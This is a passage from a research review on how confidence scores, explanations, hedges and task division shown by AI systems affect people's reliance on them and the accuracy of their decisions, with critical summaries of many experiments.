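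The extra fact about marital status might have given participants an advantage on some cases where the AI was weak, but it made no significant difference. The AI was almost as accurate without it (83% against 84% in ordinary testing), so participants may have gained little from it. Zhang and colleagues also drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence, which lowered the AI's accuracy to 75% and made weak cases more common than usual. That should have given a warning more chances to be useful. Still, with 36 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

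Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, used the same task and did find more caution. In their first study, 94 people judged 20 cases with an AI. Its confidence averaged 60% on ten cases, of which it got six right, and 90% on the other ten, of which it got nine right. The 50 people who saw these scores over-relied on the AI less than the 44 who did not, but they also under-relied on it more. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scores reminded people of the AI's uncertainty and made them less willing to follow it.

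That kind of caution tends to do more harm than good when the machine is accurate. This AI gave right advice three times as often as wrong advice, so over-reliance had to fall by three percentage points to make up for each one-point rise in under-reliance. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, over-reliance would have had to fall by nine points.

It isn't clear why scores made people more trusting in one experiment and less trusting in the other. Practice may have played a part. Zhang and colleagues' participants had 20 practice rounds and learned after every round whether they and the AI had been right, so they could see that high scores deserved trust. Ma and colleagues gave participants two practice examples. But the two experiments also differed in their AI models and in how they measured trust.

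### When the machine is better or worse than its users

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) varied both the quality of the machine and the display. They asked 135 people to sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Each person worked with one of three versions of an image-recognition network, which were clearly worse than people, about as good, and better. For each of 192 photographs, participants gave an answer, saw the network's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. About half the participants saw all 16 categories shaded in green according to the network's confidence. The rest saw only its top choice, always in the same shade.

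Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best network and lowered them by 23% with the worst. It had no significant effect with the middle one. If people would otherwise be right 70% of the time, they would be right about 73% of the time with the best network and 64% with the worst. Showing confidence also raised the odds that people would switch from their first answer by 56% with the worst network, and lowered them by 30% with the best.

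A likely reason is that the worst network's scores were also the least well calibrated. It had no extra training on noisy photographs, and its confidence did not match its accuracy on them. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think its scores may have misled people, but they could not separate the effects of poor calibration and poor accuracy. The results are also less certain than they look because each combination of network and display had only 20 to 24 people, and the analysis adjusted for the noise in the photographs but apparently not for differences between individuals.

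The shaded display showed both the network's confidence and the other answers it rated as possible. Some systems show a list of possible answers in place of a number. This list, called a prediction set, contains every answer the machine cannot rule out. Engineers usually build it with a method called conformal prediction, in which they test the machine on past cases and choose a cut-off so that the set contains the right answer in, say, 90% of them. The same rate should then hold for new cases of the same kind. A set containing only "bear" indicates high confidence, and a set of "bear, dog, cat" indicates less but still narrows the search from 16 answers to three. The set is less useful in a yes-or-no decision, where a machine with low confidence can only return both answers. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so the sets may miss the right answer more often on hard ones. The photograph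 experiment showed confidence and the alternatives together, so its results cannot show which of them changed people's decisions.

### Scores against explanations

Explanations might seem a better remedy for over-trust than confidence scores, because they address the machine's opacity directly. A user who finds none of the reasons for a decision convincing might realise that the decision is weak.

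Zhang and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, which used the same income task. Instead of a confidence score, participants saw an explanation in the form of coloured bars showing how far each attribute had pushed the AI towards predicting a high or a low income. They adopted the AI's answer about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, as did participants who had seen neither scores nor explanations. The explanations did not improve final accuracy either. But Zhang and colleagues recruited only nine new people and compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, so these results cannot rule out a moderate benefit.

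A much larger comparison had similar results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier experiments on explanations and noticed that in each one, the AI alone would have done better than the people working with its advice. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Around 100 people did each version of each task, either judging whether beer or book reviews were positive or answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and people earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which gave them a reason not to copy it.

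Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words in the review that had most influenced the AI. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time with the AI's answer and confidence. On all three tasks, people shown the answer and confidence achieved complementarity, meaning they were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out.

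Bansal and colleagues also tried varying the explanation with the AI's confidence. The display always gave reasons for the AI's answer, and it added reasons for the second choice when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often on the unsure cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not rise. This was partly because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 review texts in its less confident half, so people who grew suspicious still had to find and correct the seven errors without changing the 18 right answers.

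This experiment is good evidence that these kinds of explanations add little to a confidence score. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the score, because every group that received the AI's answer also saw its confidence. The AI's answers alone might have produced most of the gain.

### Which cases to leave to people

A designer can also use an AI's confidence to decide which cases people see at all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web for evidence. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI language model, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the experimenters recalibrated these estimates against known answers. A probability near 50% indicated low confidence, and one near 0% or 100% indicated high confidence.

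In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. When the AI's probability was 50%, so that following it would have been no better than a coin toss, their own judgement was right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. They therefore handled weak advice fairly well but gave too little weight to strong advice.

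In the second stage, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The table gives the accuracy of each arrangement and the calculated accuracy of the AI alone.

| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
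| The AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Showing the AI's probability raised people's accuracy by about three and a half points. The people in the first row received no AI advice on individual statements, so this gain can't be attributed to the confidence score alone. Accuracy did not suffer when the AI could report only 24%, 57% or 81% (roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true") instead of an exact probability.

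The best results came from letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest. With the work divided this way, showing people the AI's probability made almost no difference. Most of the benefit of the confidence score came from sorting the cases, which did not require anyone to interpret the score correctly.

When the work is divided, nobody checks the cases that the AI decides. A statement that the AI gives a 75% chance of being true is accepted as true, and one in four of those is false. The arrangement also depends on good calibration, which Agarwal and colleagues could achieve because they had a large database of statements with known answers. People may soon have little to add on this task. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best division of work would barely outperform the AI alone, assuming that people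 would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

Sorting matters less if people can learn to use strong advice properly, so it helps to know why the fact-checkers did not. They put less effort into cases where the AI was confident, but they were also too sure of their own judgment. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Agarwal and colleagues modeled statistically how people combined their own evidence with the AI's, and conclude that nearly all of the under-use came from this overconfidence and hardly any from distrust of the AI. Two of the three researchers had attributed the same failing in the chest X-ray experiment to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may differ between professionals and laypeople, or between tasks.

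### Correcting people's own confidence

If overconfidence makes people ignore good advice, correcting it should help. Ma and colleagues had seen signs of this in their first study, where people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly showed more over-reliance and more under-reliance. In a second study, they tested three ways of improving the match on 241 people, who predicted incomes without an AI. One group was asked to think of reasons their answers might be wrong, another bet coins on their answers, and a third received feedback on their confidence in a practice session. Feedback and thinking of reasons improved the match but betting did not, and people found thinking of reasons tiring.

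Ma and colleagues therefore used feedback in their third study, with 117 people. Before the main task, 57 of them made practice predictions and learned after each one whether they were right and whether they had been too sure or not sure enough. At the end of the practice, they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. All 117 then judged 20 cases with an AI that displayed its confidence.

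When the people who had received feedback disagreed with the AI, they sided with whichever party was more confident more often than the others did. They also rejected correct advice less often and made more accurate final decisions, but their over-reliance did not fall significantly.

Compared with people who had received no feedback, those who had received it made fewer errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more errors when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Teaching people to heed confidence scores thus makes them depend more on the quality of those scores, and even a well-calibrated machine is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high.

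The gain in accuracy may also not come mainly from better self-knowledge. People who received feedback were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, compared with 75% for the AI, and the advice did not raise their accuracy significantly. The practice session showed them the correct answers, so it probably taught them to predict incomes as well as to judge their own certainty. A group that practised with correct answers but without feedback on confidence would have separated the two effects.

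### The pooled evidence

Many of these experiments had only 20 to 60 people in each group, so some could easily have missed a modest benefit. Pooling experiments can make such a benefit easier to detect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It was first a preprint, then appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 28 October 2024 (MIT Sloan, 2024).

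Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with an AI's help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They then looked for features of the experiments that might explain why some combinations succeeded. Neither displaying the AI's confidence nor giving explanations made a significant difference. They suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on both.

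That advice is stronger than the evidence for it. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that displayed confidence with others that did not, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and machines. An average can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. In the photograph experiment, scores helped with the best network and hurt with the worst, so pooling the three networks would have suggested that scores hardly matter. Vaccaro and colleagues did find that results varied far more than chance would produce, and they acknowledge having too few studies to test how features work in combination. Their result is reasonable evidence that adding a score to an AI system does not reliably help, but much weaker evidence about well-calibrated scores given to people who can do something useful with a warning.

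Relative ability mattered far more than the display. Where people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. At telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

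Vaccaro and colleagues measured complementarity, or whether people and machines together did better than either alone, while Tejeda Lemus and colleagues measured whether people did better with scores than without them. Scores could therefore still be useful with strong machines.

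## Experiments with misleading confidence scores

Many real systems report more or less confidence than their accuracy justifies. To study the effects, some researchers have scripted machines to give wrong confidence scores. These experiments suggest that people rarely notice the fault unless someone tells them about it or they soon learn which answers were right. Even people who notice often fail to make better decisions.

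### When the label misleads

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw the answer of a supposed AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The experimenters had scripted the system to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which still made it more accurate than people in a pilot study, who had been right only about 26% of the time.

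The label was helpful on eight puzzles, meaning the system was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It was misleading on seven, where the system was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The remaining five had a medium label. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with helpful labels, but by only 2 points on those with misleading labels.

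Fregosi and colleagues report over-reliance and under-reliance as odds. For over-reliance, they took the cases where a participant started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one, and divided the number of wrong final answers by the number of right ones. For under-reliance, they did the same division for cases where the participant started with a wrong answer and the system gave the right one.

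| Puzzles | Over-reliance odds | Under-reliance odds |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful label | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Misleading label | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Wrong advice led participants to abandon a right answer 12% of the time when the confidence label was helpful and 32% of the time when it was misleading. Misleading labels had a larger effect when the advice was right. Participants who started with a wrong answer failed to correct it 35% of the time when the system was right and confident, but 86% of the time when it was right and the label was misleading.

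The first two rows of the table largely repeat the high and low rows. Wrong advice with a misleading label is wrong advice with a high label, so the over-reliance odds are the same. Participants tended to accept high-confidence answers and reject low-confidence ones, which worked only when the label was helpful. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was helpful on eight and misleading on seven, so following it was little better than tossing a coin.

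Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed the mismatch, because they rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label was helpful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the ratings also depended on the label, averaging 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low. If high-confidence labels were more common in the helpful set, that alone could explain the difference.

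The experiment had no group that saw the advice without labels, so it can't show how much of the 20-point gain came from the labels and how much from the advice. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always had the same label, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the difference in results between labels. For example, wrong advice misled participants less often at medium confidence than at low confidence, which is hard to explain by the labels alone.

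Fregosi and colleagues describe their helpful labels, which were high for right answers and low for wrong ones, as "well-calibrated". This pattern is closer to perfect discrimination, because calibration is a property of many decisions taken together. The result therefore fits with Li and Steyvers' dot experiment.

### When every score runs high or low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested calibration more directly. They asked 126 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants were right about 65% of the time alone, and a scripted AI was right 70% of the time. The three groups of 42 differed only in the AI's average confidence, which was 60% (underconfident), 70% (correct on average) or 80% (overconfident). Individual confidence scores varied by up to 15 points around the average.

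Participants judged ten practice photographs with the AI's help, without learning the correct answers. They then read definitions of the three kinds of AI and said which kind they had. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one chose correctly. Random guessing would have produced about 14 in each group. Most participants thought the AI's confidence was appropriate.

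This is understandable, because over ten photographs, an AI that is 80% confident and 70% accurate makes only one more error than its scores imply. Even someone who knew all the correct answers could easily attribute the extra error to chance.

Participants then judged 30 more photographs, again without feedback. Li and colleagues later repeated the experiment with another 126 people and told each of them which kind of AI they had. The table shows the results of both experiments. The adoption rate is how often people switched to the AI's answer, and the last column shows how much their accuracy rose after they saw the advice.

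| AI's average confidence | Told about it? | Identified the fault | Adoption rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | No | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | Yes | – | 59% | 12.5 points |
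| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |

When people were not warned, a ten-point error in the confidence scores in either direction lowered their accuracy by about five points. Those with the overconfident AI adopted 41% of its wrong answers, while those with the well-calibrated AI adopted 28%. Those with the underconfident AI more often failed to switch to its correct answers.

An ideal user who knew about the error would have lost nothing, because they could have added or subtracted ten points.

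### Why a warning did not help

In the second experiment, participants read before the practice photographs whether their AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and confirm that they had understood. They also learned after each practice photograph whether their final answer had been right, and at the end how accurate the AI had been. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI then identified the fault, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people in the first experiment.

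With the overconfident AI, people who were warned adopted fewer of its wrong answers (32%, down from 41%), but they also failed more often to switch to its right answers. With the underconfident AI, people should have followed the advice more once they knew that its answers were better than its scores implied, but their adoption rate barely changed.

Li and colleagues found that people who had received the warning lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its scores. On a seven-point scale, their trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 among people who had not been warned. For the underconfident AI, the figures were 4.4 and 5.0. Both AIs were still right 70% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge machines by social standards, so that overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

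The wording of the warning may also have contributed. It gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its example of an overconfident AI was one that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points and twice the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a typical score of 80% would get 60%, which is below the 65% that people achieved alone, and might then reject advice worth following. Participants would have had to calculate the real gap themselves from the AI's accuracy in practice.

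People who received the warning also received feedback, and they took part in a separate experiment from those who were not warned, so the effect of the warning alone is uncertain. Li and colleagues consider better calibration the fundamental solution, but they think users still need to know when a machine's scores are unreliable.

### When people see the mistakes

People notice faulty scores much more readily when they learn after each decision whether the machine was right. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence score. They said whether they thought the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions were about invented facts, such as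 which painting someone had discovered in a hidden vault, so participants could not know or look up the answers and had to rely on the confidence score.

On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, which gives an AUC of about 0.96. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these scores calibrated, but strictly speaking they were not, since every answer with confidence above 55% was right. The ECE implied by these ranges is about 0.27. Participants who saw only normal questions still gave the correct verdict 89% of the time, close to the 91% they would have achieved by accepting every answer above 45%. Participants could learn to use badly calibrated scores when the scores separated right answers from wrong ones well and feedback was constant.

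For another group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 incorrectly with confidence between 70% and 100%, then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. These participants bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents in the group without the fault, and their verdicts were correct 78% of the time. They earned 4.0 cents per question after the fault, compared with 5.2 cents in the other group. A third group instead saw five correct answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. Their bets fell less, but they earned almost as little, at 4.2 cents per question.

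Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One such answer had no statistically significant effect on bets, but three did. After nine, participants' verdicts were correct only 72% of the time up to question 40, compared with 92% in the group without the fault. In the last 20 questions they partly relearned how to read the scores and their accuracy recovered to 84%, but they still bet 5.8 cents, a cent less than the other group.

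The loss of trust also spread to other types of question. In a version of the game with trivia and mathematics questions, confidently wrong answers to one type lowered bets on that type by 0.94 cents and on the other type by 0.53 cents.

Participants could bet on the AI being wrong as well as right, so the size of a bet reflects trust in the score more than trust in the AI's answers. The lower bets may also have been reasonable. After question 15, participants had seen the score fail badly on a third of the questions, and nobody told them the fault was over. Caution cost them money only because the experimenters had made the machine reliable again. If the fault had returned, betting less would have limited their losses.

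### Exaggeration that helped

Misleading scores can sometimes improve decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) exaggerated an adviser's confidence and found that people's final answers became more accurate.

The researchers first recorded how 246 people responded to roughly calibrated advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. Each question had two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI. It was more accurate than individual participants on every task, but participants moved their marker only about half the time.

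Vodrahalli and colleagues used these records to build a statistical model of how people respond to advice. One part predicted whether a person would move the marker at all, and the other predicted how far. They then searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers as good as possible according to the model. They considered changes of the form

```
displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α·a + β))
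```

where a is the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are zero or greater. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the score unchanged. Raising β to 1 turns 60% into 80% and 80% into 92%, and no score can then be below 73%. The recommended answer always stays the same. The search chose a large β, so that even weak advice appeared fairly confident.

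Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the result on 50 new American participants per task, giving some the original scores and others the exaggerated ones. Accuracy improved more with the exaggerated scores on nearly every task. In a further test in Britain, the advantage was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement in accuracy across both countries was statistically significant.

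The likely explanation is that exaggeration reduced under-reliance. Suppose a person and an adviser disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions and the adviser is right on 70 of them. If exaggerated confidence makes the person follow the adviser on ten more of these questions, chosen at random, they will gain about seven right answers and lose about three. If the adviser is right on only 40 of the 100, they will gain about four and lose about six. Exaggeration of this kind makes people follow more wrong advice as well as more right advice, so it improves their accuracy only if the adviser is right in most of the disagreements.

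This may explain why the overconfident AI in Li and colleagues' experiment made decisions worse. It was right 70% of the time, only five points more often than the people it advised, so they had little to gain from following it more. Vodrahalli and colleagues' adviser was right on 87% of the city photographs, compared with 71% for people alone. On the paintings, where they found the largest benefit in Britain, the adviser was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%. Exaggerating confidence helps most where people trust the machine too little, so it is a poor remedy for over-trust.

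### Adjusting for how people weigh probabilities

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, had a different reason for changing the scores. They drew on prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula for the weight that people give to a probability p is

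```
w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)
```

where γ measures the strength of the distortion and a value of 1 means none. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. With that value, people treat a 90% chance roughly as if it were 79%, and a 10% chance as if it were 17%. The correction applies the formula approximately in reverse. A true probability of about 80% appears on the screen as about 90%, in the hope that people will treat it as 80%.

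Nizri and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, another 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve loans. Each experiment had five groups, which saw different versions of the probabilities: a neural network's original figures, recalibrated figures, recalibrated figures with the correction for prospect theory, original figures with that correction, and figures like the corrected ones but with outcomes that the experimenters had chosen at random. All participants learned the outcome after each of their 20 decisions.

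Recalibration alone made little difference to people's decisions, although it reduced the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Decisions tracked the predictions significantly more closely when the correction was added than with recalibration alone. Participants reported about the same trust in all groups except the one with random outcomes, where trust was lowest. So people who received feedback could tell that a forecast was worthless, but they apparently did not notice a calibration error of several points.

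Decisions that track the predictions more closely are not necessarily better. Nizri and colleagues did not compare the outcomes of people's decisions, and in the rain experiment there was no correct answer about whether to cancel. The correction also pushes the displayed figures towards 0% and 100%, and more widely spread figures tend to correlate more strongly with people's responses even if people interpret them no better. The group with random outcomes saw equally spread figures and had a lower correlation, but those participants could learn to ignore the forecasts, so this comparison doesn't show whether the wider spread explains the higher correlation.

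### The price of a useful falsehood

An obvious objection to both methods is that they show people false figures. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their exaggerated scores can mislead users. They say their method is "not currently suitable for practical use" and that they aimed to show why designers should take human behaviour into account.

The objection applies less clearly to the correction for prospect theory. If people take a displayed 90% to mean an 80% chance, then showing 90% when the true chance is 80% gives them an accurate belief. But prospect theory describes how much weight people give a probability when they choose, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who acts as if 90% were 80% may still believe that the chance is 90%, in which case the correction gives them a false belief to produce a better choice. The correction also misleads anyone who uses the figure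 in a calculation, such as a loan officer working out an expected loss, and anyone whose γ is far from the average.

Exaggerated scores may also stop working over time. They produce confidently wrong answers, which lowered bets in the game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, so users who learn the outcomes may come to distrust the machine. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people no feedback on individual questions and acknowledge that users might adapt. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two sets of results, partly because the earlier experiments did not examine how trust changes over time.

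The benefit also depends on the machine remaining much more accurate than its users. If its accuracy falls, for instance because a hospital starts treating a different kind of patient, the same exaggerated scores will give people less reason to doubt the machine and lead them to accept more errors. Li and colleagues add that a company with an interest in the outcome could adjust confidence scores to steer users into choices that harm them. They leave open whether to forbid all such adjustments or to allow well-meant ones.

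Designers can also try to reduce under-reliance without falsifying anything, for example with the feedback on people's own confidence that Ma and colleagues tested.

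## Experiments with confidence shown by language models

In most of the experiments so far, the machine gave a short answer, such as a city or an income bracket, and any sign of its confidence appeared separately. A language model writes prose, and readers can infer confidence from the tone and length of an answer even if the screen shows no score. A single answer also often makes several claims, some much less certain than others. For example, a model might correctly describe what a medicine treats and then give the wrong dose in the same assured tone.

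### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of a language model's uncertainty its readers perceive. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers, with explanations, from one of three models and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They saw no confidence scores. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, had answered trivia questions.

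The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token-probability confidence. For an exam question, this was the probability the model gave its chosen letter relative to the other letters. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". They call the difference in calibration between readers and model the calibration gap, and the difference in discrimination the discrimination gap.

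| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did little better than guessing. The models' token probabilities contained information that could have warned them, but little of it appeared in the models' prose.

The readers' calibration error was also much larger than the models'. Readers judging GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.29, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others. On the exam questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy, probably partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers used to better performance would guess too high. Guessing too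 high cannot explain the discrimination gap, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves the AUC unchanged.

### Longer answers seem more reliable

In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that the models had written in nine styles. Each explanation expressed low, medium or high confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", and then gave a long rationale, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median length of 115 words and the short ones 34.

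Readers gave higher estimates when the model sounded surer and when its explanations were longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no rationale. Both figures are probably low because the researchers varied the wording independently of the model's confidence, so "I am sure" did not indicate a right answer.

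According to Steyvers and colleagues, models may write so persuasively because developers train them on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier findings that models hedge little and state an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

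A system could instead match its wording to its token-probability confidence, writing "I am not sure" only when that confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with data from their second experiment by keeping only readers' estimates for explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence.

Both gaps narrowed for all three models. Readers' calibration improved substantially, though it generally remained worse than the model's. The evidence for better discrimination was very strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and moderate for PaLM 2. This was a reanalysis, so a working system might do better or worse. The readers had seen many phrases that did not match the model's confidence, so they had little reason to take any of them seriously.

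In the exam experiments, people also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. Matched wording improved their estimates but not the accuracy of their answers. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. As in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a warning did little to help people who could not improve on the machine's answer.

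Words are also a coarse way to express a probability. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured how often people would rely on a trivia answer that opened with a given phrase. People relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. But they relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on "I'm quite sure it's" 92% of the time, although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. The percentages are all multiples of four, so each may rest on only about 25 responses. Still, a model that picks between near-synonyms for style could change how much people rely on it.

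### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges affect decisions. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. Most participants saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The responses were right on four questions and wrong on four. Everyone could also search the web.

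One group saw the AI system's responses without hedges. For a second group, half the responses began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group worked without the system.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% |
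| System without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| System with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| System with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference to agreement and accuracy. The improvement came from questions that the system got wrong. People without the system still did best, probably because 93% of their answers drew on their own web searches, compared with 19% in the group that saw the system's answers without hedges.

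The researchers chose at random which responses to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the response was right. The hedges must have improved accuracy by making people warier in general, which helps when the system is wrong half the time. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right. At these rates, random hedges would reduce overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the corresponding changes were a gain of 15.2 points and a loss of 11.7, which puts the threshold at about 57%. These figures are rough because each effect comes from only four questions and fewer than 100 people.

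Impersonal hedges may have worked better than first-person ones at making people doubt particular answers, although Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have a stronger effect. In the impersonal group, people agreed with hedged responses 14 points less often than with unhedged ones, compared with 6 points less often in the first-person group. First-person hedges may have lowered trust in the whole system, including its unhedged responses. The first-person group was less willing to use the system in future, and more of its members blamed the hedges on the system's limitations (21% against 7%). The impersonal group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. The experiment cannot settle which wording works better, because the difference in agreement between the two groups was small and not significant.

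General warnings can also lower overall trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people who received structured information about the risks of using language models for health questions rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 among 116 who received none.

### Hedges that follow the errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares a model's own hedges with hedges that the researchers placed on all of the incorrect turns and no others. People judged an AI's turns in a joint task. With the researchers' hedges, acceptance of incorrect turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns barely changed.

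Another version used a measure of the model's own uncertainty to place the hedges. About 69% of the hedged turns were wrong. Acceptance of those errors fell less, from 57% to 41%. Acceptance of correct turns that the model hedged fell much further, from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of unhedged errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%.

None of the effects of the model's own hedges was statistically significant, so their sizes are uncertain, but their directions are plausible. False alarms can be especially harmful because people would otherwise accept most right answers. Once a system hedges some answers, people may also read the lack of a hedge as a sign that an answer is safe, as the British mammogram readers seem to have done with unmarked regions.

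### Scores for answers, steps and words

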